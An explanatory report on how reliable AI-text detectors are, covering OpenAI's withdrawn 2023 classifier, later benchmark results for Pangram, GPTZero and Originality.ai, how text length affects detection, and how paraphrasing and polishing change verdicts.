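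### OpenAI's own classifier

On 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI put a new public classifier on its website. Schools and universities were worried about students handing in ChatGPT's work, and Fortune (2023) described the classifier as a way for teachers to check homework. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, warned at the launch that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes".

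OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a language model trained to tell human responses from machine ones. OpenAI collected texts it believed people had written, including some of the web text used to train its models and people's answers to InstructGPT requests. It split each text into a prompt and a response, then had a variety of models, its own and other companies', respond to the same prompts. Pairing texts on the same topic should keep a classifier from judging a text by its subject.

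OpenAI set the threshold high, so that the website labeled a text "likely AI-written" only when the classifier was very confident. On what OpenAI called a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier gave this label to 26% of the machine texts and 9% of the human ones. At that 9% rate, a teacher who checked 100 essays that students had written themselves could expect it to wrongly flag about nine.

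The same classifier had done far better on another collection. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* gives its AUROC on the validation set as 0.97. Developers normally set aside a validation set from the same material they train on, so its texts resemble the training examples. With the bell-curve assumption used above, an AUROC of 0.97 would mean catching about 91% of machine texts while flagging 9% of human ones. The classifier caught only 26% of machine texts in the challenge set, so the validation result alone would have made it look more ready for use than it was.

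OpenAI listed the classifier's weaknesses in the announcement. It was very unreliable on texts of under 1,000 characters, unreliable on computer code, and much worse in languages other than English. It could not tell whether a person or a machine wrote very predictable text, such as a list of the first thousand prime numbers. People could edit machine text to evade it, and OpenAI was unsure whether detection would have the advantage in the long run. A high score did not rule out a false accusation. OpenAI warned that the classifier sometimes confidently labelled human writing as machine text, and that it could be extremely confident in a wrong answer on text very different from its training data.

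OpenAI took the classifier offline on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy", and said it was researching better ways to trace a text's origin. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) described the withdrawal as quiet. Other companies' tools were spreading quickly at the time. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software to universities, had recently announced that its detector had checked 65 million essays in three months.

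The best-known independent comparison of many of these tools is *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* by Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023). Jabarian and Imas cite it as an example of research that is now out of date because the tools it covered relied on old techniques. The comparison still matters for an accusation made in 2023, when those were the tools people had.

### How accurate detectors are now

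The best commercial detectors have improved greatly. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on the same 1,992 human passages that the old RoBERTa detector failed on. The passages were news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. For each passage, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models wrote a counterpart of similar length and content.

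The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5, except in the last column, where Jabarian and Imas adjusted each detector's threshold so that it flagged no more than about 0.5% of the human passages. This lowered the thresholds for Pangram and Originality.ai, so they missed less machine text. The ranges run from the easiest of the four models to detect to the hardest.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed | Missed with false flags capped at 0.5% |
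|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2 detector) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | Over 99% |

GPTZero has a 100% here despite its good results in the other columns because it gave about 14 of the 1,992 human passages scores close to the maximum. It flagged the same share of human passages whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, and no setting could clear those passages without also clearing nearly everything else. OpenAI had warned that classifiers could make such confident errors.

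At a threshold of 0.5, the RoBERTa detector missed few machine-written passages, but only because it flagged almost every passage, including human-written ones. When Jabarian and Imas limited its false flags, it detected almost no machine-written text.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, tested later versions of the same three commercial detectors in 2026 and looked harder for machine text that they miss. It gathered 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three current models then wrote new pieces, either from a short request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog" or by imitating the style of five real passages by one of those writers.

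| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Missed, plain request (of 297) | Missed, imitating an author (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

All three detectors caught nearly everything that a model wrote from a plain request. When the model imitated an author, they missed 10% to 18%, and scientific writing was the hardest to detect. Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro copied a scientist's style, although there were only 33 such passages. So a result of "human" from a good detector is weaker evidence than a flag, at least when someone may have tried to disguise the text.

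Of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai flagged, 16 were fiction, about 10% of the fiction in the test. The other two detectors did well, flagging none of the 495 human passages. If the passages were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. They were not fully independent, since each author contributed five.

Desai and colleagues published the largest of these tests in December 2026. They compared Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose AI models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. The general-purpose models received only an instruction to judge who wrote the text, with no examples or web access.

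| Detector | Fully machine-written texts caught | Trusted human documents flagged (of 9,687) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | about 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | about 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | about 208 |

One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs, which sells Pangram, and another works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. But Jabarian and Imas, who reported no conflicts of interest, also found Pangram the most accurate of the detectors they tested.

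Asking a chatbot whether a machine wrote something has only recently become a useful method. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on a smaller sample in which guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o, released in 2024, judged the authorship of the wording correctly 55% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in late 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026. Anyone who accused a writer in 2024 because GPT-4o had called the text machine-written was relying on a judgment little better than chance.

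### What clean test sets leave out

To count false flags, researchers need texts that certainly came from people. They usually use writing published before ChatGPT, as Jabarian and Imas and Epoch AI both did. Such texts may be easier to identify as human than the student essays or new short stories whose authorship is disputed. Half of Jabarian and Imas's human passages came from novels published before 2000. Some of the oldest had no full stops, so a detector could tell them from a model's imitation without having learned much about modern prose. Most of the collections that Desai and colleagues used are public, so a detector may have seen the same documents in training.

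Researchers also remove doubtful documents, which can include some of the difficult ones. Desai and colleagues started with 11,689 human documents and left out 2,002, mostly because they suspected machine translation. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 0.7% of the full set, or roughly 80 documents, but only about 10 (0.1%) of the documents that remained. It therefore flagged between 3% and 4% of those the researchers had removed. Some of these flags may be correct, since machine translation is a kind of machine writing. But a person who writes a text in one language and translates it with software might well call it their own work, and the 0.1% rate would not reassure them.

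Researchers can measure false flags precisely on old text, but not on recent writing, which people are most likely to dispute now. When Desai and colleagues tested the general-purpose models on news published after all the models had come out, the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram, another detector, classified as human. That is higher than on the older texts, but nobody knows how many of these flags are mistakes, because Pangram's classification is the only evidence that the articles are human, and some may have come from newer models.

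The figures also often exclude mixed text. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on human writing that a model had polished, because the datasets labeled even lightly edited text as machine-written and Pangram did not. Epoch AI used only passages that were entirely human-written or entirely machine-written.

Recent tests include thousands of human documents from before ChatGPT, so they give a fair idea of how often a current detector would falsely flag a published English author from 2020 to 2023. They are much less useful for estimating how often it would miss GPT-3 text. Epoch AI tested only models from 2026, and Jabarian and Imas put their GPT-3.5 analysis in an appendix because they regarded the model as outdated. Pu and colleagues found that classifiers missed GPT-3 text when they had not been trained on it, so a current detector's "human" label on a story from 2021 does not rule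 out GPT-3 unless the detector's maker has kept such text in its training data.

### Why one tool's error rate cannot stand in for another's

The tests above make it hard to justify a single figure for "AI detectors" in general, though people often use one to defend or attack a flag. On one set of human passages, at the same threshold, Pangram flagged none and the RoBERTa detector flagged 95%. An editor could have found both detectors online in 2025.

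The same company's detector can have very different error rates in different tests. Jabarian and Imas found that Originality.ai flagged about 0.1% of human passages, many of them from old novels. In Epoch AI's test, which used a different version of the tool and modern short fiction, it flagged 10% of the human-written texts. A short-story writer who relied on the 0.1% rate to judge a flag from this tool would trust the flag far too much.

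Mitchell and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2023), who found several detectors biased against people writing in a second language. A detector's average accuracy on professional English prose is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on an essay by someone still learning English.

The error rate also changes over time, because companies update detectors without telling their users. For this reason, Epoch AI recorded the exact version of each detector. A person can now run an old disputed text through a better detector, and the new result deserves more weight than the original flag. But the new detector's low error rate doesn't show that the 2023 detector was right.

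Nobody can now repeat a check made with OpenAI's classifier. A writer it flagged in the spring of 2023 has only two published rates to go by, the 26% of AI-written texts it caught and the 9% of human-written texts it wrongly flagged. OpenAI measured those rates on a set of texts that may have had little in common with the writer's own.

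## How much text does a verdict need?

Many disputed texts, such as product reviews and forum comments, are shorter than the 1,000 characters that OpenAI's 2023 classifier required. Each token gives a detector only a little evidence, so in a short text random variation can easily outweigh the combined evidence.

### Why length helps

Suppose a detector scores every token, and machine tokens score slightly higher on average than human ones. Over n tokens, the expected gap between a machine total and a human total is n times the gap for one token. The random variation in the totals grows only with the square root of n, because unusually high and low scores partly cancel out. Four times as much text therefore makes the gap twice as large relative to the random variation.

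In an invented example, the tokens are independent and the average gap is 0.1 standard deviations per token. (The standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from its average.) Over 100 tokens, a typical machine total is then one standard deviation above a typical human total. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts sits about 2.3 standard deviations above the human average, which gives these results:

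| Length | Gap, in standard deviations | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (about 40 words) | 0.7 | 5% |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 1.4 | 18% |
| 800 tokens (about 600 words) | 2.8 | 69% |

Catching 80% would take about 1,000 tokens with a gap of 0.1 per token, but only 250 with a gap of 0.2, because the length needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. A better detector can therefore work with much less text. The classifiers that Pu and colleagues trained on the right model reached about 95% accuracy on 120-token texts, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.3. Extra text doesn't help if there is no gap, and OpenAI's readers did no better on 500-word GPT-3 articles than on 200-word ones.

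Tokens in real text are not independent. After "the United", for example, the word "States" gives a detector almost no new evidence. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, account for this by treating a text as if it had fewer tokens. In their simulation, where each token's score partly depends on the one before, 200 tokens provide as much evidence as about 108 independent ones. With the same adjustment, the invented detector would catch 10% of machine texts at 200 tokens instead of 18%, and 40% at 800 tokens instead of 69%.

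Errors caused by a writer's habits don't average out over a longer text. If a person writes so plainly that their tokens score 0.05 above the human average, halfway to the machine average, the same detector would wrongly flag about 2% of their 50-token texts but 18% of their 800-token texts. Extra text reduces random error, but it also makes the detector more likely to mistake this person's usual style for machine writing.

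### Text that fools people can be easy for software

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, measured how text length affects detection by readers and software. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and three ways of choosing each token: top-k sampling with k at 40, nucleus sampling with a cumulative probability of 96%, and sampling from the whole vocabulary. The human texts were web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. The researchers cut the texts to ten lengths between 2 and 192 tokens and trained a separate BERT classifier for each combination of length and sampling method.

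Readers saw the first 16 tokens of a passage and guessed whether a human or a machine had written it. The excerpt then doubled in length and they guessed again, and this continued until they had seen all 192 tokens. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were right only about half the time even at full length, so the researchers recruited university students and went through ten examples with them as a group before they started. The table compares the students with the classifiers on full-length passages, where the model had continued from a single word of human text.

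| Sampling method | Classifier accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 77% |
| Unrestricted | 79% | 71% |

Students had the most trouble recognizing top-k text because it has few odd words, but the classifier detected it most easily because it overuses common words the most. Cautious settings that made a model's prose smoother therefore also made it easier for the right software to detect.

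Both groups did better on longer excerpts. At 16 tokens, the students' most common answer was "possibly human", and most of their mistakes were mistaking machine text for human. They needed more text to decide that a passage was machine-written than to decide that it was human. Among the ten students who judged at least 26 passages, accuracy at full length ranged from 58% to 85%.

When the model wrote without a human-written prompt, the classifiers for nucleus and unrestricted sampling improved from 55% accuracy on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on the longest. The top-k classifier was already above 80% at 16 tokens, partly because a top-k model with no prompt can begin with only 40 different tokens. It was about 90% accurate on texts of two tokens, but starting the text with one human-written word reduced that to about 65%.

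Like OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, the classifiers could fail when the sampling method changed. At full length, the classifier trained on top-k text was 57% accurate on nucleus samples and 44% accurate on unrestricted ones, which is worse than guessing. The classifier trained on nucleus text kept 78% to 81% accuracy on all three kinds of text. Someone who suspects that a machine wrote an anonymous comment doesn't know which model or settings would have produced it.

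### Is there always a length that is enough?

Two papers from the spring of 2023 seem to disagree about whether detection can work. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) is mostly about paraphrasing software that disguises machine text, but its last part gives a limit that applies to every possible detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine writing. TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probability that a human writes it and the probability that a machine does. It is 0 if the two write every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both.

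For example, suppose people and a chatbot only ever reply to a post in one of three ways:

| Reply | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| "Great point" | 40% | 50% |
| "I disagree" | 30% | 30% |
| "Source?" | 30% | 20% |

The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that no detector can exceed this limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595, barely better than guessing. The best possible detector for these replies would reach 0.565. The share of machine texts a detector catches cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human replies could catch at most 11% of machine ones. Catching 90% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

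Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept this limit for a single text but reply that a tester often has more than one, such as the posts of a Twitter account that may be a bot. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between whole collections of posts approaches 1 as the number of posts rises, as long as the TV for a single post is above zero. In the invented case above, the best detector's AUROC would rise from 0.565 for one reply to about 0.81 for 25 replies and 0.96 for 100. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV roughly quadruples the number needed. If the texts depend on one another, the tester needs even more.

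The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents the reply to Sadasivan and colleagues as an objection that their result ignores length. But they define total variation distance (TV) over whole sequences of tokens, so their limit already rises for longer texts if TV does. The two theorems use the same formula and are consistent. The remaining dispute is over how large TV is for the text in question.

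Nobody can directly measure the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue from simpler cases that better models will have a smaller TV. In one, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared the order in which the groups appeared in human and machine text. Larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human writing. But replacing words with groups can hide differences but not create them, so the true distances may be much larger than these estimates.

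The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text must be at least a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so later detectors give some evidence about it. Pangram's results in the tests by Desai and colleagues imply a TV of about 0.97 or more for that collection. Better models have not yet made detection impossible for texts of that kind.

Neither theorem establishes how reliable a verdict on one short comment is. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit rules out a reliable verdict when TV is small, as it probably is for comments like "Congratulations, well deserved!", which people and chatbots both write. Chakraborty and colleagues show that some amount of text would be enough for a reliable verdict, but a single comment may be far too short. Their best possible detector also requires the exact probability that a human would write each text, which nobody knows.

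Their experiments with real detectors support the general trend. The AUROC of detectors available in 2023, including OpenAI's RoBERTa detector on text from *gpt-3.5-turbo*, rose from about 0.5 on the shortest excerpts to about 0.9 on the longest. In another test, a simple word-counting classifier improved from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. That gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent passage would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. The rest may come from how the researchers built the pairs, for example if the same passages appeared in both training and test pairs.

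### The minimum lengths that makers set

Most makers refuse to judge texts below some length, but they disagree about where the line should be. Weber-Wulff and colleagues listed the limits of the free tools of 2023 in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*. They ranged from 25 words for a tool called Content at Scale to 1,000 characters for OpenAI's classifier, which The Decoder put at about 150 to 250 words. Several later limits are no stricter:

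| Detector | Minimum | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 50 tokens | 2023 |
| GPTZero | 250 characters | 2023 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 1,000 characters | 2023 |
| Turnitin | 150 words, then 300 | 2023 |
| Pangram | 50 words | 2025 |
| Originality.ai | 100 words on its website, none for direct access by other software | 2026 |

Turnitin doubled its minimum word count within weeks of launch because its detector was more accurate on longer work, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). It also changed how it counted the first and last few sentences of documents, where it had found more false positives. Its current guide, *File requirements for an AI writing report*, still requires at least 300 words of continuous prose.

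Pangram (2025) uses the word "delve" to explain its detector's minimum text length. The word was nearly 15 times as common in its machine texts as in its human ones, but people can still write it, so the detector needs enough surrounding words to assess how the writer uses it.

Meeting a detector's minimum length doesn't guarantee an accurate score, and software may still score texts that are shorter. Originality.ai's help page, *Minimum Word Counts For Scans*, warns that detection is less accurate on texts under 100 words, but the company accepts shorter texts submitted through other software. A score in a screenshot might therefore come from a text too short for the detector's own website.

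### Accuracy on short passages

Janga and Zhan tested three detectors, none of which needs training examples, on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. The human texts came from Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, and two small open models, Llama and Mistral, wrote the machine texts. The table covers two of the detectors: one that measures how predictable a text is to GPT-2, and Binoculars, which compares a text's perplexity under two related models. They set a separate threshold for each length so that each detector would flag about 5% of human passages.

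| Length | Machine texts caught, GPT-2 predictability | Machine texts caught, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 4% | 11% |
| 50 tokens | 10% | 22% |
| 100 tokens | 21% | 29% |
| 200 tokens | 36% | 59% |

At 10 tokens, the predictability test flagged machine text no more often than human text. Janga and Zhan estimate that the test would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts, though they tested nothing longer than 200. They recommend that a detector give no verdict on texts too short for it to catch a useful share of the machine-written ones.

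A detector's threshold may also suit only long texts. Average scores vary more in short texts, so more human texts exceed the threshold by chance. If a threshold flags 1% of human texts at one length and the human average stays the same, it will flag about 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter. When Janga and Zhan used a Binoculars threshold set for 200 tokens, it flagged 17% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29% at 10, against a target of 5%. The predictability test flagged only 1% at 10 tokens. GPT-2 predicts the first words of a text poorly because it has little context, so short passages look more human. The test therefore misses more machine text at short lengths.

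A trained classifier can learn to treat shortness as a sign of machine writing. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detection in Kazakh, found that a classifier with its default threshold wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts. Training on texts of matched length cut this rate to 13.2%. Adjusting the threshold for each text's length cut it to 1.5% even without matched-length training, and the classifier still caught 79% of 50-word machine excerpts. The study recommends that tools accompany each score with their error rate for texts of that length.

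In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a classifier wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it correctly cleared. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

The best commercial detectors do far better. Jabarian and Imas separately tested detectors on human passages of under 50 words and counterparts written by the same four 2025 models. Depending on the kind of text, Pangram wrongly flagged between 0% and 2.5% of the human passages, and GPTZero between 0% and 3.3%. Pangram missed at most 1.5% of the short Amazon reviews written by any one model, and GPTZero missed up to 13%.

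The detectors did worst on news, where Pangram missed 22% of the passages by one model and GPTZero missed 44%. But judging by the percentages, there were only nine news passages per model, so Pangram missed two and GPTZero missed four. The researchers also appear to have fitted the thresholds to the test passages, which makes the error rates lower than a user should expect. They had to leave out Originality.ai because it rejected some passages as too short.

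### Pooling several posts

An accuser who has only a short comment can look for more text by the same author, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' Twitter example. In the invented example with a gap of 0.1 per token, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches 5% of single 50-token machine-written posts. If it scores ten such posts together, it catches 46% of the sets at the same false positive rate.

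This calculation assumes that one source wrote all ten posts. If a machine wrote only the disputed post, the detector would flag the collection about 2% of the time, so pooling would usually hide the machine text. If the author wrote only the disputed post and a machine wrote the other nine, the detector would flag the collection 38% of the time, and the accuser might wrongly apply that result to the disputed post. A pooled flag is evidence that the person often uses a machine, but it doesn't establish who wrote a particular text.

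More posts by the same person also repeat that person's habits. If a detector scores a writer as machine-like because their prose is plain, pooling ten of their posts will make that mistake look more convincing. Checking the posts one at a time and reporting only the worst score makes a false accusation more likely. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector has nearly a 10% chance of flagging at least one of ten human-written posts, if its errors are independent.

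## What do editing and paraphrasing do to a verdict?

Many disputed texts are mixtures of human and machine writing. A student may correct a chatbot's draft, or ask a chatbot to correct their own. Fraser and colleagues list several such mixtures in their survey, and four of them need separate treatment because people disagree about the right label for different reasons:

| How the text came about | Most defensible label | Who disputes it |
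|---|---|---|
| A machine wrote it and a person edited it lightly | Machine | Writers who regard the edited version as joint work |
| A machine wrote it and another model reworded it | Machine | Hardly anyone, since no person chose the words |
| A person wrote it and a machine polished it | No agreed label | Researchers, detector companies and conference organizers, who draw the line in different places |
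| A person wrote it and inserted machine passages | Both, passage by passage | Anyone who needs one verdict for the whole document |

### Machine text that a person edits

"Machine" is a fair label for a machine draft in which a person has changed one word in ten. It becomes less fair as the person changes more, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes false. *MixDetect* (2026) therefore measures the degree of machine involvement instead of sorting texts into classes. Its software estimates how much of a text a model has shaped and how strongly, then multiplies the two. This score falls when people edit machine text. An audit by the news outlet Indicator found that small changes to short passages could reverse Pangram's verdict.

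### Machine text that another model rewords

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues measured how rewording affects detection. They trained a paraphrasing model on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. The paired passages have the same content in different words, so the model learned to reword text while keeping its content.

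The researchers collected 300-token texts from three models, including GPT-3.5 (*text-davinci-003*). Some texts continued a Wikipedia passage from its first two sentences, and others answered a question at length. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts written for the same prompts, then counted the machine texts it caught before and after rewording. DetectGPT caught almost none of the GPT-3.5 texts at that setting, so they reported its results at a 20% false positive rate. The table shows the GPT-3.5 results, with the heaviest rewording.

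| Detector (false positive rate) | Wikipedia texts caught | After rewording | Answers caught | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier (1%) | 30.0% | 15.6% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| GPTZero (1%) | 7.1% | 1.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DetectGPT (20%) | 26.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's summary reports a larger drop, from 70.3% to 4.6%, but that is for DetectGPT on text from GPT-2 XL. The detectors missed most GPT-3.5 text even before rewording, and OpenAI's classifier did almost as well on the reworded answers as on the originals. DetectGPT changed most. After rewording, it flagged human-written Wikipedia texts more often (20%) than machine-written ones (4.5%).

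The rewording mostly preserved the meaning. A program that compares meanings scored 88% of the reworded Wikipedia texts and 98% of the reworded answers as closer to their originals than two human translations of the same passage are to each other on average.

Paraphrasing makes machine text harder to detect because detectors rely on word choice. Suppose GPT-3.5 wrote "The council delayed the vote because three members were absent", and a second model turned this into "With three members away, the council put off voting". The meaning is the same, but the second model chose words using its own probabilities, so they no longer match the words GPT-3.5 was likely to choose. A test that looks for those words finds little evidence, and a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's text no longer finds the stock phrases it learned.

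A model that rewords text leaves patterns of its own, which newer detectors may recognize. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) used software to reword machine-written reviews of scientific papers. Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them "AI" or "Mixed", and GPTZero 86.7%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used other rewording software and found both detectors far less reliable. A "human" verdict therefore doesn't rule out reworded machine text.

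### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a remedy that relies on content instead of style. The company that runs a model would store everything the model writes, and software would flag a disputed text if its similarity to the closest stored output passed a threshold. The theoretical limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved for detectors doesn't apply, because the search uses the company's records as well as the text.

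The researchers tried matching text to stored answers by meaning and with a standard search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The formula worked better. With 3,000 stored *text-davinci-003* answers and a false positive rate of 1%, it found every unaltered answer and 96.2% of the heavily reworded ones, while OpenAI's classifier found 38.1% of the reworded ones.

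Because a real provider would have far more outputs to search, Krishna and colleagues also built two databases of 15 million outputs each, written by a smaller model. As the number of stored outputs grew from one million to 15 million, the share of reworded passages the search found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of old books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. They expect the method to keep working at the scale of ChatGPT, which they estimated would produce about five terabytes of text a month, but nobody outside such a company could test that. The search found less than a quarter of reworded passages when it had only 20 tokens of text, and improved little beyond about 50.

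The method has several other limits:

- A company can search only its own records, and nobody has complete records for models that people download and run themselves.
- Models can recite famous texts from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. The search would then flag a human text, unless the company also checked the training data.
- A search service could reveal what other customers had generated. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting it to trusted users, such as teachers, and returning only a yes or no.

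If the search returned only a yes or no, an accused writer would still have no second text to compare. The search could also flag people who wrote their own essays. If a student pastes a draft into a chatbot for correction, the corrected version goes into the database and later matches the essay the student hands in. To see that the draft came first, the company would need to store the student's request too. For a story from 2021, the search would work only if OpenAI had kept what GPT-3 wrote that year.

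### Human text that a machine polishes

Polishing can also lead to the opposite error, where a detector flags a text that its author mostly wrote. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five models polish 300 human texts, including blog posts, emails, news stories and speeches. Each text was polished to 11 degrees, from "extremely minor" changes to edits in 75% of the words. After removing versions that drifted too far from the original meaning, they ran about 14,700 polished texts through 12 detectors. The table shows results from four of the detectors on texts polished by Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

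| Detector | Untouched texts flagged | Flagged after "extremely minor" polishing |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 6.8% | 52.3% |
| ZeroGPT | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| GPTZero | 7.5% | 64.7% |
| Pangram | 0% | 42.6% |

These figures probably exaggerate the risk to an ordinary user of the commercial tools. Saha and Feizi chose the threshold that gave each detector the best accuracy on their own sample. For Pangram, that threshold was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a text that scored 0.02 counted as flagged, although most users would read that score as "human". The edits were also larger than their name suggests. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for extremely minor changes, the polished text differed from the original by about 15% on a standard measure of edit distance.

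The size of the edit often made little difference to the verdict. OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing, so a flag from such a tool is almost no guide to how much a language model changed the text.

Polishing triggers flags partly because the model adds its own words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as common in machine-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. A few such words in an otherwise human essay may also make an experienced reader suspicious.

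Later studies used the detectors more as their makers intended, but still got very different results. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash refine published scientific abstracts, giving it only the abstract. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After refinement, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the rates were 80% and 49%, though some of those authors may already have used a model. The researchers call this light editing, but the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to correct the grammar.

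In their study of peer reviews, Saha, Juneja and colleagues gave the models narrower instructions, asking them to improve grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the structure, meaning and technical content. The original reviews all dated from 2017 or earlier. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. These rates exclude reviews labelled "Mixed", so they are not directly comparable with Karr and colleagues' figures. If a reviewer also gave the model the paper, or forgot to tell it to preserve the content, the model could add new material, and the detectors labelled such reviews "AI" significantly more often.

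Pangram can also miss extensive rewriting. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested it on abstracts that models had rewritten. Depending on the field, Pangram called between 26.5% and 45.2% of them "fully human-written", so two authors in the same field who used a model in the same way could easily get opposite verdicts. It wrongly called only one of 5,000 untouched abstracts "fully AI-generated".

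More machine editing can make older detectors less likely to flag a text. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) built OpAI-Bench, a collection of mixed texts, by having models edit a growing share of the sentences in human documents over eight steps. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 16% of the untouched student essays, 20% of those in which a model had polished 15% of the sentences, and only 8% of those in which a model had edited half the sentences.

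### Machine passages in a human text

Any single label for a document with inserted machine passages is partly wrong, so it is more useful to identify which passages came from the machine. Bsharat and colleagues asked Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to identify sentences that a model had rewritten, which are probably harder to find than sentences a model wrote from scratch. When half the sentences in each document were machine-edited, Haiku classified 63% of the sentences in student essays correctly, but only 48% to 51% in news, government reports and abstracts, about the same as guessing.

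Some organizations score a long document in pieces and count the flags. Saha and colleagues report that the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rejected 178 submissions in 2026, 18.4% of the total, because the detector Pangram had flagged a large share of their text. If errors in different pieces were independent, a 3% error rate would almost never produce flags on half of a polished paper, but they may not be independent, because one author's habits run through the whole paper.

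### Why the same edit gets different labels

These studies disagree partly because they define machine text differently. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as machine prose, however light the edit. In the lightest version in Bsharat and colleagues' collection, the model changed a median of 2% of the words, or about ten words in a 500-word essay. Pangram estimates the amount of editing from how much of the wording has changed, and calls a text "AI-assisted" only above a certain threshold. If Pangram calls that 500-word essay human, it is correct by its own definition but wrong by Desai and colleagues' definition.

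*IdeaLens* (2026) applies a third standard, based on who had the ideas. Using the same collection, it counted every flag as a false positive because the ideas were still the person's. This included flags on the final version, in which a model had rewritten almost every word. The rules that writers must follow add further standards. The table compares the standards on one essay.

| Standard | Model changed 2% of the words | Model rewrote every sentence, same ideas |
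|---|---|---|
| Benchmark used by Desai and colleagues | Machine prose | Machine prose |
| Pangram's labels | Usually human | Assisted or machine, depending on the changes |
| *IdeaLens* | Human | Human |
| Rule that allows polishing only | Allowed | Allowed if the content is unchanged |
| Rule that bans language models | Violation | Violation |

Whether a detector's verdict on polished text counts as an error depends on how the study labels that text. The same detector, run on the same texts, can produce many misses in a study that labels them machine-written and many false positives in one that labels them human. Anyone who quotes an error rate for edited text needs to know which label the researchers treated as correct.

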